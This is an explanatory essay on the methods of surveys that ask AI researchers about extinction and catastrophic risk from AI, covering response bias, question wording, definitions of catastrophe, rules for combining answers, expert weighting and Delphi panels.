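*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of people who had published in the previous year at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Anybody could rebuild this list. Grace's team wrote to everyone on it whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 took part, and Grace puts the response rate at 15 per cent. The 2022 survey used only two of the venues and had 738 respondents, who gave similar answers about existential risk.

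If a survey accepts only people on a fixed list, worried people cannot join because a worried friend sent them the link. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University answered a slightly reworded version of one of the ESPAI's extinction questions. Before the event, their median answer was in the band from 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers who answered the ESPAI. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but nobody can say exactly how much, because the audience also picked from bands instead of typing a number and answered more than two years later.

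Grace's team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50 each, about $100,000 in total. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. An invitation to a survey about human extinction would have attracted people who already found the subject important.

The team also tested its questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. This is an easy way to find terms that only one community understands, such as "mesa-optimizer".

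To keep the survey short, the organisers put most questions to only a random 5 to 50 per cent of respondents. They also randomly assigned respondents different versions of the same question, so that they could attribute any large difference in the answers to the wording rather than to the people.

For the main extinction question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One alternative version added "within the next 100 years", and another covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Nearly everyone answered one of these three versions. Everyone also received a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, including the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median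 answer was 5 per cent for three of these four questions and 10 per cent for the other.

About 68 per cent of the respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He thought that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made respondents assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at everything. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an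 alarming conclusion.

His point about the assumption applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the three versions of the extinction question, which a respondent who thinks such machines are impossible can answer with a figure close to zero. This matters when people quote the results. If a respondent gives a 50 per cent chance that the machines will ever exist, and a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, the chance of reaching that outcome through the machines is only 5 per cent, so a journalist who quotes the 10 per cent without the condition doubles the figure.

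Dietterich's wider complaint is that the survey focuses on how much to worry instead of on careful analysis of each risk. Asking about extinction can also influence the answers, because a researcher who had never thought about it might infer from the survey that serious people consider it possible, and so hesitate to enter zero. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, and that the main extinction question came at the end. This reduces the problem, although everyone had seen extinction mentioned by the end. An organiser could measure the effect by asking a random group the extinction question before any other question about risk.

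Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. If respondents imagine different events, they are answering different questions. Specifying one mechanism would make the answers easier to compare, but would leave out every other route to extinction. The ESPAI instead asks a random subset of respondents to explain their answers in writing, which shows some of what they had in mind.

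Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, questioned the list, which leaves out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on the ethics of AI. Nobody knows whether people who publish there would have given lower figures, but the ESPAI's results describe people who publish at technical venues, and "AI researchers" is a somewhat misleading name for that group. Mitchell also ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email asking her to do work. She suspected that the respondents were disproportionately junior people who get less email.

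Critics have also pointed out that AI Impacts received money from funders associated with effective altruism, some of which have supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Grace says money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that they spent much of it on payments meant to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate distortion, but it is less reassuring about unintended bias, since people who think extinction is important will naturally write more questions about it.

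### The people who did not answer

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who do not. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 per cent. The ESPAI's 15 per cent is therefore ordinary. But the response rate alone does not show how biased the results are, because the bias also depends on how much non-respondents' opinions differ from those of respondents.

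Some of the missing people started the survey and gave up. Grace can show that they hardly matter. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, and about 95 per cent of those who got there answered the extinction question. Suppose that everyone who left or skipped the question would have given a lower figure than everyone who answered it. If a fraction *m* of the whole group is missing, the true median is the answer found at this point in the recorded answers, counting up from the lowest:

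(0.5 − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

If 5 per cent of respondents are missing and all of them would have answered below the median, the true median is at about the 47.5th percentile of the answers collected. If another 5 per cent of those remaining are missing in the same way, it is at about the 45th. Grace found that the answers at both points were still 5 per cent, so even the worst case leaves the reported median unchanged.

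The formula gives no such protection against bias from the 85 per cent of researchers who never took part, because when more than half of a group is missing, its median could take any value. Grace therefore offers several other kinds of evidence that the non-respondents are not very different from the respondents.

The invitation didn't reveal the extinction questions, so few people could have refused because of them. Around 15 per cent of those who looked at the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only its first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, whose staff are known for their pessimism. The response rate barely changed, although she admits this was not a careful experiment.

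Safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had given the highest figures in the survey, removing them would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which is still 5 per cent.

Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given the social impacts of such machines little or very little thought, and had discussed them a few times at most, also gave a median of 5 per cent. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey in order to warn others about a danger they had rarely discussed.

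The team also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the list. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have made the survey look less alarming.

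This evidence makes it very unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5 per cent. But the researchers who replied may still differ in temperament from those who didn't. Those who enjoy speculating about the distant future may be more likely to reply than those who think it is a waste of time, and they may also find extinction more plausible. This could affect every subgroup, including people who had thought little about AI's impacts, because everyone in them had chosen to reply. If researchers who put the risk at 5 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they could make up half of the respondents but only a third of those invited.

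Some researchers do refuse because of their opinions. When the 2024 survey gave non-respondents a link for explaining why, only 12 people used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents had reasons of this kind. They would be about 8.5 per cent of everyone invited, and if all of them thought the risk negligible, the true median would again be near the 45th percentile. Grace is therefore right that their absence would have little effect, provided that the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, which comparing ages, countries or job titles cannot establish.

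The median is also less sensitive to changes in opinion than it looks. The 45th and 50th percentiles are both exactly 5 per cent, so many respondents must have chosen that round number, and typical opinion could shift somewhat without moving the median. The mean answer to the main extinction question was 16.2 per cent, and it would change more than the median if a few very worried people joined or left the sample.

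Grace suggests learning more by paying some people much more than $50. If an organiser offered $500 to a few hundred randomly chosen researchers and most of them replied, their answers would show what reluctant people think. Lower estimates from this group would mean that the ordinary sample was more worried than researchers in general. This approach would still miss people like Dietterich, who objected to the questions and may not have wanted the money.

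### Asking about worries instead of predictions

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking AI researchers for any predictions in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the resulting figure hides the diversity and uncertainty that are normal in science. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers' views were valuable as evidence of how people close to the technology currently see its risks, not as predictions.

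The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint server since 2020, and invited a random sample of 99,516 in the summer of 2024. The team sent two reminders and did not pay respondents.

| | ESPAI, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Started the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
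| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |

Grace puts the O'Donovan survey's response rate at 4 per cent, counting only the responses that the team analysed, while O'Donovan's team puts it at 7.6 per cent, counting every survey that somebody started. At either stage in the table, the ESPAI's response rate was about two to three times as high. O'Donovan's team also did less to find out how non-respondents differed, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. Their larger sample doesn't make up for this, because adding more people who are willing to answer gives no information about those who aren't.

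Their main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the survey team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk. On a separate question, 87 per cent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an official survey. But researchers and the public chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

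O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. The figure does show that few researchers think of extinction first, but it doesn't contradict the ESPAI's median of 5 per cent. A person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

The 3 per cent also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4 per cent, and its example was a worry about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with people's interests. Adding it to the categories for existential risk, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety would give up to 12 per cent. That total is too high because some of those answers had nothing to do with extinction, but the original 3 per cent may be too low.

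The surveys have more similar results than their publicity suggests. Most respondents to each were positive about AI overall. More than half of the ESPAI's respondents also thought that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Predictions can also show how much respondents disagree, unless people quote only the median. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

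An open question can reveal concerns that the organisers hadn't thought of, which a request for a probability cannot. About 5 per cent of O'Donovan's respondents named hype as their greatest worry. Open questions can also show which beliefs go together. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were much more likely to mention existential risk or alignment than those who did not (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and much less likely to mention hype. An organiser can use both methods in one survey by asking the open question first, so that no other question suggests what respondents should worry about.

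### When wording changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference. The ESPAI's best-known example concerns when machines will be able to do all human work. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not whether companies replace their staff.

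The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, 69 years later. Yet an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the word "task" does not bring to mind. Respondents may also have understood occupations to include physical work, or may have pictured employers adopting the machines despite the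 instruction to consider only feasibility. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some of these explanations involve a real difference in meaning between the questions, and if those are correct, part of the gap is not a framing effect.

Another comparison is cleaner because the event stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of machines that can do every task. The other half estimated the chance of such machines within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first group put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The organisers do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. Using only one version would have made the survey look much more certain than it should.

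The extinction question had two versions, with a median answer of 10 per cent for the one about people's inability to control AI and 5 per cent for the general one. These medians cannot both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

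A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bouchard (2025) cites in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, found the largest effect. When participants gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When they gave it as "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

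Grace thinks it unlikely that the ESPAI's respondents typed "5" when they meant something tiny. Somebody who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt they had to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10 per cent or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant a minute risk. She adds that she knows of only one study with this result, and that the lower figures are not necessarily better. The examples may have corrected people who were unused to small probabilities, or they may have suggested that extinction belongs in the same range as lightning strikes. An organiser could give each format to a random half of an expert panel, then show people who gave very different answers the other format and ask which figure they would stand by.

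### What counts as a catastrophe

Wording can also change which event respondents are estimating. People often compare estimates of "catastrophic risk from AI" that refer to very different outcomes. The table below shows how several studies' definitions classify two imaginary events. In one, AI permanently takes control of the world but kills few people. In the other, terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills two million. One of the studies, from MIT, used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

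| Study and definition | Permanent AI control, few deaths | Virus kills two million |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Counts | Does not count |
| ESPAI: "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" | Probably counts | Unclear |
| XPT, extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | Does not count | Does not count |
| XPT, catastrophe: more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years | Does not count | Does not count |
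| MIT Delphi study: a million deaths or $100 billion in damage | Counts only if the damage is large enough | Counts |

The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is some 800 times higher than a threshold of a million deaths. Covid-19 killed far more than a million people, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage. Someone could be nearly certain that AI will one day cause a catastrophe by the lowest of these standards and still think extinction almost impossible.

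The definition of the danger affects the estimate even when the same people answer. The XPT's AI experts rated an AI-caused catastrophe four times as likely as AI-caused extinction, and a newspaper could quote either probability as the experts' view of the danger.

Grace considers the ESPAI's broad wording one of the survey's main weaknesses. Her team included disempowerment to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity's story without killing everyone, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to extinction. She suspects the share is low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes. Reports that half of AI researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" therefore go beyond what the respondents said. The simplest remedy is to ask separately about extinction and about permanent loss of control without extinction, and add the answers.

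### A share of votes reported as a probability

Organisers can also misdescribe the answers to a question they wrote themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report from LEAP, described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It gave the average expert's probability of the rapid scenario as 23 per cent. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

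The average share of the panel that a panellist should expect to choose an answer can be very different from the most likely share. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10 per cent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 per cent, but the most likely share is 10 per cent. Her best answer is 26 per cent if the organisers penalise the square of her error and 10 per cent if they penalise its absolute size, and neither matches the 20 per cent chance she gives rapid progress.

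Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem after publishing a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 November 2025 that mainly criticised the scenarios. Six days later, Bouchard added that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote, for example, doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 per cent chance of winning. The blogger titotal raised the point with the Forecasting Research Institute and persuaded its researchers. By 2 December, they had corrected the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

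The question asked panellists to predict the panel's votes because organisers can count votes and reward accurate predictions of them. They cannot score a direct forecast of "rapid" progress, since people may well disagree in 2030 about whether it happened. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the method on these grounds. But some panellists probably overlooked that they were predicting other people's opinions and gave their own probability of rapid progress. The correction made the report describe the question accurately, but it could not show how respondents had understood it. If the organisers had asked each person for both a prediction of the votes and their own probability, they could have scored the prediction and reported the probability.

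Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no separate option, and a "slow" scenario with so much progress could raise everyone's expectations. Murphy replied that the question asked only for the best match, so people who expected less could still choose "slow". He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. That disagreement is a reason to begin with a description of what AI can do today, so that respondents who predict slow progress start from the same place.

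### A majority for slowing or stopping

The same checks apply to a survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This policy question avoids some of the difficulties of forecasting, because researchers can know what they would like governments or companies to do without predicting the future.

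However, the result combines people who want to slow AI development with people who want to stop it. Somebody who wants six more months of testing before each release counts toward the same majority as somebody who wants a permanent ban. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so the distinction can decide what a majority supports. "Slowing" is also ambiguous. A researcher might favour an international agreement but oppose a slowdown by American companies alone, and would have to guess which one the question was about.

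A small majority is also more sensitive to who replies than the ESPAI's median is. Suppose that 55 per cent of respondents supported slowing or stopping, and that supporters were one and a half times as likely to reply as opponents. Only about 45 per cent of the people invited would then support slowing or stopping. A difference that large is easy to imagine if the invitation mentioned catastrophic risk, but less so if it described the topic as vaguely as Grace's did. The response rate alone wouldn't show whether supporters were more likely to reply, so a reader would need to see the invitation, the list of people who received it and any comparison with those who didn't answer.

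Organisers can reliably detect a change in opinion only by putting the same question to the same kind of sample twice. The result is therefore not reliable evidence that researchers have become more worried since the 2023 ESPAI, whose respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The next ESPAI could provide a reliable comparison if it keeps its questions, nearly all of which have stayed the same since 2016.

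## Combining the answers into one figure

Aggregation means combining several people's judgements into one figure, and the result can depend heavily on the method. The median answer to the ESPAI's main extinction question was 5 per cent, while the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times as high. A newspaper could quote either as the view of AI researchers.

Combining answers makes sense when ten people estimate the length of a room by eye. Some guess too long and others too short, so the average is usually closer to the true length than a typical guess. This works only if everyone is looking at the same room and their mistakes partly cancel.

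Estimates of AI risk may fail on both counts. If one respondent pictures the death of everybody and another pictures a permanent loss of control, their average doesn't estimate the probability of either event. Respondents who have read the same arguments may also make the same mistakes. If every answer has an error with variance *σ*², and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* answers has an error with variance

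*σ*² [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Adding respondents reduces the error that is independent between them but not the error they share. If the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.3, a panel of 100 is little more accurate than three people whose errors are independent. Taking the median made short-range forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) a good deal more accurate, so the errors in those forecasts partly cancelled, but nobody can check whether errors in forecasts of extinction also cancel.

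### Three rules for one panel

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. An organiser could report the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds, which is less familiar but popular among forecasters. To calculate the last of these, the organiser converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. The table also shows what happens if the most sceptical panellist lowers their answer from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent.

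| Rule | Original panel | Lowest answer changed to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 1.4% |

The mean suits a reader who thinks that one panellist is right but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers somebody who hears 10 per cent from one expert and 1 per cent from another and cannot tell whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 per cent. The difference can be far larger. Most people would stay off a balcony if one engineer gave it an even chance of collapsing tonight and another gave it one chance in a billion. The mean of those two estimates is 25 per cent, which fits that caution, whereas the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 32,000.

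The drawback of this caution is that low answers hardly affect the mean. In the panel of five, the person who said 50 per cent contributes 10 of the 15.1 percentage points. If the sceptic has found a good reason to think catastrophe almost impossible, the mean will barely reflect it.

The median protects the result from typing errors and from people who exaggerate to sway it, but it also ignores how far apart the answers are. If the two most worried panellists lowered their estimates to 6 and 7 per cent, the median would still be 5 per cent.

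The geometric mean of the odds works best if people tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a number of percentage points. Suppose the right answer is 1 per cent, and one person's answer is ten times too low and another's is ten times too high. The mean of their answers, 0.1 and 10 per cent, is about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1 per cent.

This rule also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose the panel learns something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so every panellist triples their odds. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.9 per cent whether the organiser combines the answers before or after the update. The mean of the probabilities gives 34.8 per cent if the organiser combines first and 26.7 per cent if the panellists update first.

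In tests on forecasting questions that have since resolved, the geometric mean of the odds has tended to score somewhat better than the plain mean. But the two methods hardly differ when forecasts are near the middle of the scale. For forecasts of 20 and 40 per cent, the geometric mean of the odds gives 29 per cent and the plain mean gives 30. Estimates of the probability of extinction are often near zero, where the methods differ most and where nobody has outcomes to test them on.

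People are least reliable when they express very small probabilities. A single answer of 0 makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Few people can say whether they think a risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and the study that asked for answers as "1 in X" found that the format alone could move the median by much more than that hundredfold difference. Reporting only the geometric mean therefore relies heavily on a distinction that respondents may not have meant to make. Publishing the individual answers alongside any combined figure lets readers see how much the choice of combining rule matters.

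### Weighting people by their test results

All three rules give every panellist the same weight. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, instead weights panellists by how well they answer test questions. Cooke (2007) says such methods aim to treat experts' judgements as scientific data, under transparent rules. The ice-sheet study used this kind of weighting.

The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert judges the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

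To measure the mismatch, the organiser compares the observed share in each of these four groups, *sᵢ*, with the expected share, *pᵢ*. For *N* questions, the statistic is

2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the approximate probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's ranges were accurate. An expert with 1, 8, 10 and 1 true values in the four groups scores about 0.97. An overconfident expert with five in each group scores about 0.0001, because half of the true values lie outside ranges meant to contain 90 per cent of them. Another score rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise experts could do well by making every range enormous. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organiser can exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Narrow ranges can hardly make up for the overconfident expert's calibration score, which is about 7,000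 times lower than the first expert's.

The model depends on test questions that require the same skill as the question of interest. An organiser can ask specialists in ice sheets to estimate past measurements they haven't memorised. For AI risk, an organiser could ask about the cost of training runs, the speed of government responses to past accidents or the spread of past epidemics. Each question would test knowledge relevant to one part of the problem, but none would test whether a person can judge the aims of a system more capable than any that exists.

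Weighting participants by their accuracy on short-range forecasts instead would probably have changed the XPT's combined estimate little, because that accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Any change would have come partly from rewarding luck. Cooke's model is more promising for the parts of the problem with measurable answers, such as how quickly an engineered virus would spread.

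### When experts disagree about causes

David Keith, who had interviewed climate scientists with Morgan, argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that combining judgments seldom makes sense when experts hold different views of how the system works. The share of experts who favour a causal model is not the probability that the model is correct. If four out of five panellists belong to one school, their majority may reflect whom the organiser invited more than the truth about AI.

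A combined figure can also hide a disagreement between experts who give the same answer. One expert might put the risk at 20 per cent because competing companies will cut corners on safety, and another might put it at 20 per cent because a single dominant project will use AI to seize power. Any method of averaging gives 20 per cent. But merging the competing companies into one project would reduce the risk on the first expert's model and increase it on the second's, so a policymaker who saw only the average would miss the disagreement that matters most for the decision.

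Morgan's 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also discusses when it makes sense to combine judgements. Morgan prefers to run the policy analysis separately with each expert's answers and see whether the conclusion changes. No combined figure is needed if the conclusion stays the same, but if it changes, the policymaker has learned that the decision depends on which expert is right.

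The policymaker must still decide. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 2 per cent. Two of the five panel members are below that threshold and three are above it. A policymaker who rejects the safeguard has implicitly given the sceptics most of the weight. The choice of rule can also determine the decision. All three rules give a figure above 2 per cent for the original panel, but after the sceptic's change the geometric mean of the odds falls below it.

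An organiser can help the official without choosing the weights. For example, the most sceptical panellist estimates the risk at 0.1 per cent and the most worried at 50 per cent. If one of their two models must be right, and the official gives the worried panellist's model a probability *w*, the overall risk is 0.5*w* + 0.001(1 − *w*), which exceeds 2 per cent once *w* is above about 4 per cent. The official then only has to judge whether the worried panellist's model is at least that probable, not exactly how probable it is. This is consistent with Keith's point that counting experts is a poor way to weigh models, though somebody still has to weigh them.

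### MIT's Delphi panel

The Delphi method lets panellists respond to one another before anyone combines their answers. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s, and a three-round study typically takes three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. The team, based largely at MIT, recruited through direct invitations, nominations by participants, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people it reached by direct invitation or nomination, 163 completed the survey. To qualify, experts needed either two years of relevant professional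 experience or at least three substantial research contributions.

Participants rated the severity of only those risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. As a result, the most-rated risk had 163 raters, while environmental harm had only 34. This rule keeps out people who know nothing about a risk, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also select those who worry about it most.

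The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw charts of the group's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

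| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the combined estimates for 18 of the 24 risks put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 at 10 per cent or more. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. The researchers drew strong policy conclusions from these figures, but they need careful reading.

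These figures are means, so they may not reflect a typical expert's view. If eight people gave a risk a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and two gave it 60 per cent, the mean would be 13.6 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The experts may also have been imagining different events, because "catastrophic" covered deaths, financial losses and harms such as irreversible authoritarian rule. The written comments on the risk to AI systems' own welfare showed so much confusion about the question that the team left those ratings out of its main charts.

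A reader also cannot work out the chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes will happen. With exactly a 10 per cent chance of each, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent if they were independent and 10 per cent if they always occurred together. The team did not ask about this and thinks the risks are probably correlated.

### Learning or conformity

When a Delphi panel's answers move closer together, the participants may have learned from one another's reasons or merely followed the majority. Comments from the MIT study show that some of its participants reasoned independently. One expert decided AI users were extremely vulnerable to privacy violations, because they enter sensitive data without controlling how companies store or reuse it. Another thought the panel was overlooking how often users deliberately provoke chatbots into producing toxic content. A third rejected the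 majority's view that model developers were mainly responsible for security flaws, arguing that the weaknesses lie in the systems other companies build around a model.

Such comments are good evidence that some people weighed the arguments. They cannot show how common this was, because the researchers chose which comments to publish partly for clarity and distinct reasoning. Someone who moved towards the group to avoid standing out would also have little reason to admit it.

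Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but a chart still shows participants how unusual their answers are. The MIT team, however, filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which made it easier to keep them than to change them. Answers can also move closer together without anyone changing their mind if dissenters are more likely to leave the panel. In the MIT study, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds.

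An organiser could separate these effects by showing one random group only the other panellists' reasons and another group only the distribution of their answers. If the second group changes its answers as much as the first, conformity is a likely explanation, although people may also be sensibly giving some weight to their colleagues' views. Comparing first-round and final answers from the same people would remove the effect of dropouts.

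For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the MIT team required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a minimum share to be exactly on the median. It set no such requirement for its headline results, the probabilities of catastrophe, so the finding about 18 risks is the panel's average and does not show that its members agreed.

Lorenz and Fritz tried the method with panels of AI models playing experts from different backgrounds. The models' estimates matched those of human panels on most quantities in three earlier studies, including the one on ice sheets, and differed most where every panel was least certain, such as on long-range projections. The researchers traced a persistent gap in a study of ransomware to an ambiguous question, and got consistent estimates after clarifying it. Organisers could use AI panels to find unclear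 wording before consulting experts. But agreement among several experts played by one model adds little evidence, because their errors are likely to be highly correlated.

### Recording ignorance separately

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks asking for a single probability causes part of the difficulty. He imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, the person might say one in three, the proportion among the faces they have seen.

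At least one of the six faces has a star, so Lohn puts the *belief* in a star at 1/6. Two faces are blank, so at most four could have a star, and its *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers, 3/6, represents ignorance about the unseen faces.

For AI risk, an expert would divide a total of 1 among the evidence for catastrophe (*C*), the evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and plausibility is 1 − *N*. Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. On this rule, two very different states of mind can produce the same answer of 0.25:

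| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

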